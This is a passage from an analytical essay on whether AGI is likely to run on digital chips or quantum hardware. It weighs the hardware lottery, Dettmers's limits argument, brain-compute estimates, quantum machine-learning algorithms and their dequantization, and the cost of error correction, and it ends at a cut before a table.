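Most of these cases are also poor evidence about whether an alternative to digital hardware can succeed. The Fifth Generation computers, Lisp machines and Connection Machine were all digital, and they lost to other digital machines. Only the analog chips were an alternative to digital hardware, and one failure is consistent with a success rate anywhere from 3% to 78%.

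The cases show that government money and expert enthusiasm are not enough to make a type of hardware succeed, and that the winning hardware can come from outside AI. The first electronic computers likewise used vacuum tubes that manufacturers already made for radio and radar. If quantum computers ever matter to AI, chemists or codebreakers may well have paid for them first, as gamers paid for GPUs.

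### The hardware lottery

Hooker concludes that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. She calls this the hardware lottery. Researchers had most of the methods behind today's neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but had to wait about two decades for machines that could run them well. Meanwhile, logic-based AI looked better than it was, partly because it suited the programming languages and machines of the time.

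The same thing may be happening now. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, whose designers concentrated on multiplying grids of numbers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once.

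The success of AI on digital chips is weak evidence that they are the best hardware for it, because nobody has spent comparable money trying AI methods that suit other machines. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

But the hardware lottery makes digital chips more likely to produce AGI first. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. Hardware based on new materials takes ten to twenty years. Companies will rarely spend that much on hardware for methods nobody uses, and without the hardware, researchers will rarely develop those methods.

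*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) proposes that researchers write algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, to help create a market for it. People who design quantum algorithms already do this. Doing so makes a switch to new hardware more likely in the long run, but can do little to change which hardware an AGI arriving in 2030 would use.

### Dettmers's case against digital chips

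The strongest reason to expect the run to end is that digital chips might never be good enough. Tim Dettmers, who had written fast GPU software and worked on splitting neural network training across many machines, made this case in the 2020 LessWrong thread.

1. Intelligence depends on computing power, and the brain has a great deal of it. Dettmers (2015) had earlier estimated at least 10²¹ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 managed about 0.6 × 10¹⁵ on a realistic test, so it would have to double 21 times to catch up. The essay gave 2037 as the earliest date and thought that one after 2080 was more realistic.
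2. Single chips are close to their limits. Nobody can make a transistor smaller than an atom, a given area of chip can shed only so much heat, and finer printing causes more defects. Signals can't outrun light, and larger on-chip memories are slower. In 2020 Dettmers expected chips to reach these limits within a couple of years, after perhaps another hundredfold gain.
3. Adding more chips stops helping, because they have to exchange results. Doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time. Networks designed to need less communication might gain another factor of 10 to 100.
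4. AGI is therefore "physically impossible with classical computers", and the only real possibility left is quantum computing.

Dettmers then considered two cases for quantum computers. If the overhead of correcting errors grows exponentially, they will be interesting for chemistry but useless for AI. If it grows more slowly, they will overtake digital computers in 2035 and be far more powerful by 2037, though even then it might be impossible to feed them data fast enough. Dettmers forecast AGI at around 2035 to 2037 or never, and later changed "never" to "after 2100" on a friend's advice.

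The definition of AGI was strict, requiring a system to respond as a competent person would, without "silly" mistakes. Under a looser definition that allowed such mistakes and only required solving problems better than people on average, Dettmers largely agreed with Ethan Perez, another AI researcher in the thread, that scaled-up versions of existing methods might be enough. In a follow-up comment, Dettmers added that machines might surpass people in many ways and still not be AGI, because they could never pack computing as densely as a brain that runs on 20 watts. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues falls between the strict and looser ones. It requires parity with people in every ability, which leaves room for silly mistakes because people make them too.

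#### How much computing does a brain do?

Much of the argument depends on the figure of 10²¹. Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, traced how Dettmers calculated it and thought it about 50,000 times too high. The calculation multiplies the number of synapses (connections) on a neuron by the number of its branches, as if every synapse needed a separate calculation with every branch, but most synapses are nowhere near a given branch. The two numbers should be added instead, because one could work out each synapse's effect first and then combine the results branch by branch. Byrnes also objected to how the calculation handles time and pointed out that most synapses are inactive at any moment.

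Byrnes deferred to a report by Joseph Carlsmith instead of offering a replacement figure. Carlsmith's methods mostly gave between 10¹² and 10¹⁸ operations a second, with 10²¹ at the extreme upper end. In December 2025 Byrnes added a note saying that this part of the criticism seemed more convincing than ever.

One of Byrnes's readers raised a more basic objection. The computation needed to simulate a brain is an upper limit on what AGI needs, because a program might do the same job with less. To prove that digital AGI is impossible, Dettmers needs a lower limit. He had answered a version of this objection in 2015, arguing that evolution has heavily optimised the brain because neurons use so much energy, so people who don't understand how the brain learns have little reason to think they can do better. That is a fair reason to doubt that AGI will need little computation, but it is far from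 a proof that AGI is impossible.

Even the supposed requirement of 10²¹ operations a second is no longer so far away. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that AI uses. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, which gives it a peak of 7 × 10²⁰. If the chips do useful work a fifth of the time, that is 1.4 × 10²⁰, a seventh of the requirement. (The 2013 supercomputer did more precise arithmetic, so the comparison isn't exact.) Epoch AI's *AI data centers* now lists Colossus 2 in Tennessee, rather than New Carlisle, as the largest site.

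#### What has happened since 2020

Steps 2 and 3 together allow a gain of 1,000 to 10,000 times. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 3,000 times over five years. So the 2020 forecast has not clearly failed on this point, especially as much of the growth came from buying more chips. The claim about the size of clusters looks worse. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and companies would hardly spend tens of billions of dollars on chips that slowed each other down.

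Dettmers returned to the subject in a December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, shifting the emphasis from shrinking transistors to moving data. Arithmetic improves faster than the movement of numbers to and from memory, so extra arithmetic units sit idle. Dettmers argued that GPUs reached their best performance for the price around 2018, and that later gains came from one-time improvements such as faster memory and less precise numbers, down to 4 bits. He also argued that each further step in AI would now need exponentially more resources, and that only one or two years of scaling were left.

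The essay also defines AGI differently, requiring it to do physical work. Dettmers expects robots to do such work only to a limited extent because data from the physical world costs too much to collect. The essay doesn't mention quantum computers, so it can't be cited in support of a quantum AGI. Dettmers does consider today's AI useful. A month later, he recommended on the same blog that AI agents write more than 90% of all code and text.

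Dan Fu, who works on GPU software at Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, so better software could get much more out of the same hardware. He also argued that existing models were trained on older chips and don't yet show the effect of the newest clusters. The two debated this in January 2026 in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

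The 20% figure supports both Dettmers and Fu. Dettmers describes chips that wait for data, and Fu thinks programmers can reduce the waiting. But even perfect use of the chips would give only a fivefold gain, equal to about one year of growth in training compute at the recent rate. Fu has shown that there is some room for improvement, but not that there is enough to reach AGI.

Chips have kept improving. According to Epoch AI, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip shipped became about a fifth more powerful. This doesn't show whether Dettmers is right, because his claim was about performance for the price. The two years he gave run to the end of 2027.

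### An illustrative starting range

The base rate of 87% uses only the length of the run. Knowledge of the industry should raise it, especially for early dates. No rival could realistically design its machines, build them in quantity and acquire software by 2030, so 99% seems reasonable for an AGI that arrives then. With 93% for 2040, 85% for 2050 and the same weights as before, the average is 94%.

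Dettmers's argument lowers this estimate only slightly, because if physical limits rule out a digital AGI by 2050, AGI will probably not arrive by then at all, and the question will be void. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the limits do rule it out and, if so, a 20% chance that other hardware produces AGI by 2050. The chance of both is 1%. The illustrative forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2050, so these cases make up 1.25% of those in which it arrives by then.

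Subtracting that point leaves 93%, so an illustrative starting range for digital chips is 87% to 93%. The lower figure is for someone who puts little trust in the adjustments. The remaining 7% to 13% covers quantum computers, all other kinds of hardware, and mixtures. If quantum computers get 5%, that leaves 2% to 8% for the rest.

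## Whether quantum computers speed up the work AI needs

People give quantum computers so little of the remaining 7% to 13% mainly because few known quantum algorithms would help train or run an AI. Error correction makes each step on a quantum computer far slower than a step on a digital chip, so a useful algorithm has to save a great many steps.

### What AI computing consists of

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix (a grid of numbers called weights) and applies a simple function to each result. Training runs examples through the layers, measures the error at the end and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Most of the arithmetic is therefore matrix multiplication. The examples are ordinary text, images and sound. Language models can have datasets of 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Quantum Deep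 Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025), a survey of quantum algorithms that might speed up deep learning.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices the textbook way takes about *n*³ multiplications. A quantum algorithm can produce an approximate answer in about *n*²/ε steps, where ε is the error allowed. The layers of Meta's largest Llama 3 model are about 16,000 numbers wide. For matrices of that size, with an error of 1% and ignoring constant factors, the quantum algorithm cuts the number of steps from 4 × 10¹² to 2.6 × 10¹⁰, a factor of 160.

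Language models also compare each token with every other, which takes 10¹² comparisons for a text of a million tokens. If only 100 of the comparisons for each token matter, a quantum algorithm can do the work in about a hundredth of the steps. Gundlach and colleagues judge both gains far too small to make up for quantum computers' slower hardware.

### Grover search

Lov Grover's search algorithm, from 1996, applies to an enormous range of problems. Suppose that exactly one of *N* possible answers is right, and that the only way to find it is to test them. A digital computer needs about *N*/2 tests on average. Grover's algorithm gives every answer the same amplitude and then repeats two operations. The first uses the test to reverse the sign of the right answer's amplitude. The second replaces every amplitude *a* with 2*m* − *a*, where *m* is the average of them all. With four possible answers,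 one round is enough:

| | Each wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After reversing the sign (average 0.25) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| After replacing *a* with 2*m* − *a* | 0 | 1 |

A measurement now gives the right answer with certainty. A second round would overshoot and cut the probability to 25%, so the user has to know when to stop. For large *N*, the best number of rounds is about (π/4)√*N*. With a million possible answers, that is 785 tests instead of an average of 500,000.

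Christof Zalka proved in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* that, without more information about the problem, no quantum algorithm has a better chance of success than Grover's after the same number of tests. A more than quadratic speedup therefore has to exploit some structure in the problem.

Splitting the work helps quantum computers less than it helps digital chips. If *k* digital machines each search an equal share of the answers, they finish *k* times sooner. Quantum computers finish only √*k* times sooner, because each of them still needs (π/4)√(*N*/*k*) tests. For a million possible answers:

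| Machines of each kind | Tests per digital machine | Tests per quantum computer | Quantum advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 785 | 640 times |
| 100 | 5,000 | 79 | 64 times |
| 10,000 | 50 | 8 | 6 times |

Zalka also showed that quantum computers working together can do essentially no better than simply splitting the search between them. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) describes a scheme that beats simple splitting, but by a margin that matters less as the search grows. The largest AI data centres contain hundreds of thousands of chips, so a quantum advantage that shrinks with every added machine is a poor fit for AI.

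Digital training uses the error to work out which way to change each weight, so it doesn't have to search blindly for the best settings. Even for a toy network with 1,000 weights, each 0 or 1, a blind search with Grover's algorithm would need about 10¹⁵⁰ tests to find the best of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings.

Grover's algorithm is a better match for choosing hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training starts. But the largest such search that Gundlach and colleagues know of tried only several hundred combinations. For 400 combinations, Grover's algorithm would need 16 tests, each a full training run on the quantum computer. Each combination would also have to give the same result every time it was run, because random variation between tests can destroy the speedup.

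### Linear equations and the fine print

In 2008 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published an algorithm, now called HHL, that could solve systems of linear equations exponentially faster than a digital computer. Such a system is written *Ax* = *b*, where *A* is a matrix, *b* is a known list of *n* numbers and *x* is the unknown list. Statisticians solve these systems when they fit a line to data, and some methods of training neural networks use them too. A digital computer needs *n*² steps just to read a full matrix, while the number of steps in HHL grows roughly as log *n*. HHL stores *x* in the amplitudes of log₂ *n* qubits, so 40 qubits can hold a trillion unknowns.

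The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, a short guide subtitled *Read the Fine Print*, lists four conditions for this to work:

1. The quantum computer must be able to load *b* into its amplitudes quickly.
2. It must also be able to apply an operation based on *A* quickly. The usual way is for *A* to be sparse, with only a few entries in each row that aren't zero.
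3. *A* must be well-conditioned, which means that its largest and smallest eigenvalues are not too different in size. (Eigenvalues measure how much a matrix stretches things in particular directions.) The running time grows with the ratio between them.
4. The user must need only a summary of *x*, such as the position of an unusually large entry. Reading any particular entry generally takes about *n* repetitions.

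If any one of these fails, the exponential speedup is gone.

Loading data is a serious problem for AI because its datasets are so large. Reading a trillion numbers takes a trillion steps on any machine, however fast the calculation that follows. Many proposals assume a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would hold ordinary data and let a quantum computer look up many items at once in superposition. The data could then be loaded once and used for many calculations. But nobody knows how to build a large, reliable QRAM at a reasonable cost. Aaronson adds that a QRAM must not need a separate processor for each number it stores, because those processors could solve the equations in about (log *n*)² steps without a quantum computer.

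Reading out the answer is just as much of a problem. Newton's method, for example, could train a network in fewer rounds than ordinary training, but each round requires solving a system with *n* unknowns, one for each weight in the network. HHL might solve the system quickly, but training needs a new value for every weight, so each round still takes at least about *n* steps. Gundlach and colleagues think this quantum version might beat Newton's method on digital chips, but they see no proof that it would beat the ordinary training that AI companies use.

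A more promising job is sorting training data into clusters, which developers do to remove duplicates and choose good examples. The input is huge, but the useful output, the centre of each cluster, is small. The number of steps in a quantum method called q-means hardly depends on the number of examples. However, q-means requires a QRAM and data that fall into neat clusters, and it would speed up only the preparation for training.

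### Classical algorithms that caught up

Even when all four conditions hold, a digital computer may be able to exploit them too. Aaronson describes a quantum algorithm that decides which of two groups an item resembles more. Its designers claimed an exponential speedup. But if the data are uniform enough for a quantum computer to load quickly, a digital computer can get the answer by sampling them at random. The quantum algorithm's number of steps grows as 1/ε, where ε is the error, and the digital computer's grows as 1/ε². With an error of 1%, the quantum algorithm takes about a hundredth as many steps.

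Ewin Tang found that the same was true of a much stronger candidate, a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash had designed in 2016. It came with its own method of storing the data, so it met all of Aaronson's conditions. *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) explains that the original aim was to prove that no digital algorithm could come close.

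The proof failed because the storage method helps digital computers too. It keeps running totals of the squares of the entries, which a quantum computer uses to build the right amplitudes. A digital computer can use the same totals to pick entries at random, with larger entries more likely to be picked. A small sample chosen this way captures the main patterns in customers' tastes, so the digital algorithm can make a recommendation without reading the whole table. The digital algorithm's running time, like the quantum algorithm's, grows only with the logarithm of the table's size.

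Tang's first version was far too slow to be practical. Its running time grew as about the twelfth power of the number of patterns, so ten patterns would take around a trillion steps before counting other factors. But it showed that the quantum speedup wasn't exponential, and other researchers soon found similar digital algorithms for much of quantum machine learning. In *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling*, Tang (2019) warns that loading the data may make a quantum algorithm as slow as a digital one even if no one finds a similar digital algorithm.

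The remaining gap is still large in theory. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some matrices, a digital algorithm needs about the fourth power of the number of lookups a quantum one needs. If the quantum computer needs 100 lookups, the digital one needs about 100 million. This is a much larger speedup than a quadratic one. (OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the main proof.)

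The comparison leaves out the work of storing the matrix. In these hardest cases the matrix has about 100 million entries, and the digital computer at worst reads them all. Preparing the matrix for the quantum computer also requires reading them all, so the quantum computer has an advantage only if many calculations use the same matrix. A trained AI does reuse its weights constantly, but each layer needs the whole list of results from the layer before, and the quantum algorithm supplies only one random sample from that list.

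### Trainable quantum circuits

Researchers can build a different kind of network out of quantum operations instead of speeding up ordinary neural networks. This network, called a trainable quantum circuit, has adjustable settings, such as the angle through which an operation turns a qubit. A digital computer measures the circuit's output many times, estimates the error, changes the angles a little and repeats the process.

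In many of these circuits, almost any change to the angles leaves the error nearly the same, a problem researchers call a barren plateau. For example, if the typical change in error shrinks by a factor of √2 with every added qubit, it would be about 3 × 10⁻⁸ with 50 qubits, and distinguishing it from random noise would take about 10¹⁵ measurements. At a million measurements a second, a single adjustment would take more than 30 years.

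Some designs avoid the plateau, but often in a way that lets a digital computer simulate them. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, point out that a circuit's output depends on the overlap between two objects in a space whose size grows exponentially with the number of qubits. In so large a space the two objects hardly overlap, which causes the plateau. Designs without a plateau typically keep the calculation inside a small part of the space, which a digital computer can track. The team found a way to simulate every widely used design they examined, although some of the simulations first needed measurements from a quantum computer.

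Cerezo and colleagues don't claim that this holds for all circuits, and they constructed an artificial exception. Starting from well-chosen angles might also avoid the plateau. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (July 2026), a review, reports that researchers have since proved and demonstrated an advantage for some trainable circuits that generate data, so the plateau isn't a universal barrier. But even when a circuit is hard to simulate, the lecture notes *Quantum machine learning* (2025) explain that a digital model with enough examples of the circuit's answers can sometimes learn to predict the rest without simulating it.

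### The case for quantum AI

Maria Spiropulu, a physicist at Caltech, and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab, are far more optimistic. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), they predict that AI will have become quantum by its hundredth birthday, which is 2056 if we count from the Dartmouth meeting. Both have a professional stake in the technology, and Spiropulu also co-founded a quantum networking company. Their most general argument is that because computers are physical objects, physics determines what they can do. They argue that quantum operations are the most powerful that physics is known to allow, and that the most advanced AI will eventually use them.

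They also describe abilities that digital AI seems to lack. A quantum computer could factor a 2,048-bit number in hours; they estimate that a digital supercomputer would need trillions of years. It could simulate the electrons in fusion fuel, which are almost impossible to observe because the experiments last less than a billionth of a second. Connected to quantum sensors, it could learn some properties of nature from exponentially fewer examples, which a 2022 experiment demonstrated on a small scale.

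In the illustrative answers given earlier, these abilities support the 30% for "used at all". They add little support for the 5% for "most of the computing", because an AI on digital chips could send the chemistry to a quantum computer and do the rest itself. One of Moreno's readers, who was more interested in what a superintelligence could do with a quantum computer than in what would create the superintelligence, wondered if AlphaFold, the AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, had already made quantum simulation unnecessary. Moreno thought it had not. Proteins behave mostly classically, which is why AlphaFold works, while the behaviour of electrons in molecules is much harder for digital computers to simulate.

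Spiropulu and Neven argue that quantum computers could speed up training itself. If a network has about as many weights as training examples, *n*, then *t* passes through the data take about *t* × *n*² steps. They cite a quantum algorithm that would need about *n* + *t* × log *n* steps, including *n* to load the data once. For a trillion examples and ten passes, that is about 10¹² steps instead of 10²⁵.

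A saving of that size would transform AI, but the algorithm depends on HHL and a QRAM, and Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody knows how to build a QRAM. The algorithm also applies only to very wide networks, which behave like a simpler type of model. Its designers checked that a standard set of handwritten digits meets its conditions, but Gundlach and colleagues doubt that most other data would. It gives the answers that a trained network would have given, but doesn't produce the trained weights.

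Their best point is that people discover what works in AI by trying it. Nobody proved beforehand that neural networks would learn language. Engineers found out by building large ones, and nobody can yet do the same with quantum computers. The lack of a proven speedup is therefore weaker evidence against one than it would be in a field that relied on proofs. Still, Gundlach and colleagues report that careful comparisons in small experiments have found little or no advantage for trainable quantum circuits. Aaronson, in *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, describes the known speedups for optimisation and machine learning as "either modest or specialized or speculative".

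### Proofs of an advantage on ordinary data

For years, the firmest proofs of a quantum advantage in learning were about artificial problems. In one, the learner must sort numbers by a hidden rule based on discrete logarithms, which underlie some forms of encryption. If discrete logarithms are as hard to compute as cryptographers believe, a quantum computer can learn the rule, but a digital one can do no better than guess. According to the review *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026), it is still unknown whether such an advantage extends to real data.

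A result from April 2026 is much closer to what AI needs. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), including Neven, proved in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that a small quantum computer can classify ordinary data and find its main patterns using exponentially less memory than any digital computer would need. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard.

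Quantum oracle sketching doesn't need a QRAM. As each piece of data arrives, the quantum computer makes a tiny rotation that affects only the matching part of its state, then discards the data. After enough pieces, the rotations add up to nearly the operation a QRAM would have provided. A digital computer with too little memory fails because it has to combine pieces of information that arrive far apart and can't store enough of them. In simulations with film reviews and with gene activity in single cells, the method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits, while the digital methods had to store ten thousand to a million times as many numbers.

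The data must be sparse and well-conditioned, though many real datasets at least roughly meet these conditions. A bigger limitation is that the quantum computer's advantage is in memory. It still has to take in all the data, and it needs more samples the more often its algorithm consults the data. If there are a million possible items, the algorithm consults the data ten times and the total error is 1%, it needs about 10¹⁰ samples, ignoring constant factors. Zhao and colleagues note that a digital computer with enough memory takes a comparable number of steps and may finish sooner because its steps are faster.

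AI companies do have enough memory. Sixty million numbers (a million times 60) take up less than half a gigabyte. Even 10¹³ tokens, at four bytes each, come to 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The method would be more useful for data that nobody can store, such as the full output of a particle collider.

Quantum oracle sketching is also hard to run. *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) points out that the quantum state must last until all the data have streamed in, and that today's quantum computers mostly accept complete programs rather than live data. Markidis tested preparing the rotations in advance on a digital computer, using DNA sequences. The resulting programs were still too long for existing machines, and preparing them in advance gives up the guaranteed saving in memory.

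### The argument from the brain

Some people expect AGI to need quantum hardware because they think the brain relies on quantum effects. In 1989 the physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that certain statements are true even though no algorithm could establish them, so the brain must do something no computer can. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that this happens in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, quantum states spread across many microtubules and then collapse through an undiscovered effect of gravity, and each collapse is a moment of consciousness.

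The usual objection, also raised in the 2013 LessWrong thread, is that quantum states can't last in a warm, wet brain. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the relevant states would last 10⁻¹³ seconds at most. A nerve cell takes about a thousandth of a second to fire, ten billion times longer. Hameroff and two colleagues changed some of his assumptions and got 10 to 100 microseconds, which is still too short, though they argued that cells might protect the states for longer.

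More recent evidence is thin. In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College found that rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic if they had first received a drug that stabilises microtubules. This suggests that microtubules matter to anaesthesia, but possibly for ordinary chemical reasons. Spiropulu and Neven mention unpublished data in which some isotopes of xenon are stronger anaesthetics than others. The isotopes are almost identical chemically, so this difference, if confirmed, might well point to a quantum effect. Neven has co-written a rival theory in which consciousness arises when a superposition forms, rather than when it collapses.

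Even if the brain uses quantum states, AI might not need quantum computers. If Penrose is right that the brain does something no algorithm can, that is hypercomputing, which quantum computers can't do either. If the brain only uses quantum states to compute faster, AI might still reach the same abilities in another way. Penrose's main example of what computers lack was mathematical insight, but GPT-6.1 Sol, running on digital chips, found the proof that Chakrabarti and colleagues published.

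Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, find no evidence that mind or intelligence depends on quantum effects. They argue that quantum computers can't produce superintelligence because they can't do hypercomputing, which means computing what no Turing machine can. But a quantum computer that solved the same problems as a classical computer much sooner could still be the first to run an AGI. Grabowska and Gunia thought speeding up existing AI wouldn't be enough because they saw no sign in 2024 that it was close to general intelligence, a position that is much harder to defend in 2026.

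### An illustrative chance of finding the algorithm

For a quantum computer to do most of an AGI's computing, someone will probably have to find an algorithm with a better than quadratic speedup on most of the work of training or running AI, counting the time to load the data and read out the results. No one has found such an algorithm in 31 years of research on quantum machine learning, which Tang dates to 1995.

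The rule for runs, *T*/(*T* + *t*), gives an 89% chance that this will still be true in 2030, 69% in 2040 and 56% in 2050. With the same weights as before for when AGI arrives (50%, 30% and 20%), the average is 76%, which leaves a 24% chance that somebody finds the algorithm in time.

The limits on search, loading and readout are reasons to lower the estimate, because they follow from mathematics and effort alone won't remove them. There are also reasons to raise it. Larger quantum computers will let people test ideas that nobody can prove, and AI can now do original research on quantum algorithms. But AI can also look for digital algorithms that match them, as Tang did. An illustrative figure after these adjustments is 20%.

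## What error correction does to the advantage

A quantum algorithm can take far fewer steps than a digital one and still finish later, because each reliable quantum step is much slower and takes more resources. Moreno estimates the loss at ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion.

### Why each step is slow

*Quantum computers will not be that different* (Hoefler and Troyer, 2026) puts a transistor's error rate at about 10⁻¹⁸ per cycle and a physical qubit's at about 10⁻⁴. Closing that gap takes many physical qubits for each logical qubit, and much more time.

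An error-corrected quantum computer spends much of its time checking for errors. The checks can also go wrong, so the machine has to repeat them to get a reliable result. In the surface code, the most thoroughly studied design, even a simple operation on a logical qubit takes about 25 rounds of checks. At 1.1 microseconds a round, the speed of a current superconducting machine, that comes to about 28 microseconds, according to *The Fast for the Curious* (McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues, 2025). A logic gate on an ordinary chip takes well under a billionth of a second.

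The machine also often has to wait while a digital processor called a decoder works out what the checks mean, because the next operation may depend on the answer. Engineers call this delay the reaction time, and a quantum computer's speed depends largely on it, according to *Impacts of Decoder Latency on a Utility-Scale Quantum Computer Architecture* (2025).

Some operations take far more time and qubits than others. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit only if two others are both 1, and quantum programs use it for ordinary logic such as adding and comparing numbers. The surface code has no direct way to perform this gate reliably, so the machine must first prepare a "magic state" in a separate block of qubits, then use it up to perform the gate. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* that each Toffoli gate would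 take 165 rounds of checks, or about 170 microseconds.

Digital chips also do thousands of operations at once, and a quantum computer has too few free qubits to do the same. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) considers a hypothetical future machine with 10,000 logical qubits. Preparing magic states would take up almost nine tenths of the machine, leaving room for 21 units that multiply 10-bit numbers. Each multiplication would take 200 steps of 10 microseconds, so the machine would do 10,500 multiplications a second. One Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020, does 195 trillion comparable operations a second, about 19 billion times as many.

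Moreno's figure of ten orders of magnitude is therefore about right for comparing whole machines, but a single Toffoli gate, at 170 microseconds, takes only about 500,000 times as long as one cycle of an ordinary processor.

### The break-even point

Suppose that a digital computer needs *N* steps of length *t*_c for a job, and that a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup needs √*N* steps of length *t*_q. The quantum computer finishes first if

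√*N* × *t*_q < *N* × *t*_c

Dividing both sides by √*N* × *t*_c gives √*N* > *t*_q/*t*_c. The break-even size is therefore

*N* = (*t*_q/*t*_c)²

and a job of that size takes either machine *t*_q²/*t*_c.

To illustrate Moreno's figure, let *t*_q be 1 millisecond and *t*_c be 10⁻¹³ seconds. A digital chip that runs many steps at once can complete ten trillion a second, though each step takes longer than 10⁻¹³ seconds. The ratio is 10¹⁰, so the break-even size is 10²⁰ steps, and a job of that size takes 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days, on either computer. A job of 10¹⁶ steps would take the digital computer 17 minutes and the quantum computer 28 hours. The quantum computer would be ten times faster than the digital one only on a job that took the quantum computer more than three years.

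Larger speedups change this completely. If the quantum computer needs only the *d*th root of *N* steps, the break-even job takes

*t*_q × (*t*_q/*t*_c)^(1/(*d* − 1))

| Speedup | Digital steps at break-even | Quantum steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (*d* = 2) | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 116 days |
| Cubic (*d* = 3) | 10¹⁵ | 100,000 | 100 seconds |
| Quartic (*d* = 4) | 2 × 10¹³ | 2,200 | 2 seconds |

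AI training runs are much larger than 10²⁰ steps, but a quadratic speedup would still leave a quantum computer far too slow for them. Even if the speedup applied to all 5 × 10²⁶ operations of Grok 4's training, the quantum computer would need to run 2 × 10¹³ steps one after another. At a millisecond each, these would take about 700 years. AI companies finish such runs in months by dividing the work among many chips. Quadratic speedups are therefore nearly useless for AI, but larger ones could matter a great deal.

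### The published calculations

Babbush and colleagues derived the general formula and tried it on simulated annealing, a search method that keeps making small random changes to a possible solution and mostly keeps the improvements. For a problem with 512 variables, each quantum step needed about 2,600 Toffoli gates and took 440 milliseconds. One core of an ordinary processor took 7 nanoseconds. They then let the digital side use more processors:

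| Speedup | One core | 1,000 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Simulated annealing gets at most a quadratic speedup, so the other two rows only show how much a better algorithm would help. In a second example, designed to be as easy as possible for the quantum computer, each step needed only 100 Toffoli gates. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer broke even after 2.4 hours against one classical core, but after about a year against 3,000. Decoding the quantum computer's errors would probably take thousands of classical cores anyway.

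Hoefler and colleagues calculated how much arithmetic each call to the basic calculation could contain if a quantum computer was to finish the whole job within two weeks and outperform a single custom chip with as many transistors as an A100. For 16-bit multiplication, which is common in neural networks, the limit was 45,800 operations per call with a cubic speedup and 2.8 million with a quartic one. With a quadratic speedup the limit was 0.2, so the quantum computer couldn't outperform the chip within two weeks even if each call consisted of one multiplication.

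Their quantum computer could also read only a billion bits a second, a ten-thousandth of the A100's rate. The 40 terabytes of text mentioned earlier would take almost four days to load, compared with about half a minute for the GPU. Loading it once would be tolerable, but an algorithm that had to load it a thousand times would spend ten years loading data.

The assumptions mostly favour the quantum side. Hoefler and colleagues let any two logical qubits interact directly and let all of them work at once, which no known error-correcting code allows without a slowdown. They also consider one case that would help quantum computers, in which each operation depends on the one before, so a digital chip can't work in parallel. A quadratic speedup would then allow several thousand multiplications per call. They call this case extremely unrealistic, and it is especially unlike a neural network, where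 a chip can do most of the multiplications in a layer at once.

The people who made these calculations worked for Google and Microsoft, which are both developing quantum computers. They had little reason to make quadratic speedups look worse than they are.

### How much has changed since

The largest improvement is in the Toffoli gate. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) assume that a superconducting machine can prepare magic states ahead of time, so that the reaction time limits the gate's speed. With a reaction time of 10 microseconds and a 50% allowance for other delays, each gate takes 15 microseconds, about an eleventh of the earlier figure.

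At the old speed, about six Toffoli gates fit in the illustration's millisecond. Six now take 90 microseconds. The break-even time for a quadratic speedup depends on the square of *t*_q, so with *t*_c unchanged it falls from 116 days to less than a day.

That looks like a rescue, but ten trillion steps a second is slow for a digital chip today. An H100 is about a hundred times faster, and AI companies use such chips in huge numbers. With *t*_q at 90 microseconds, the break-even times are:

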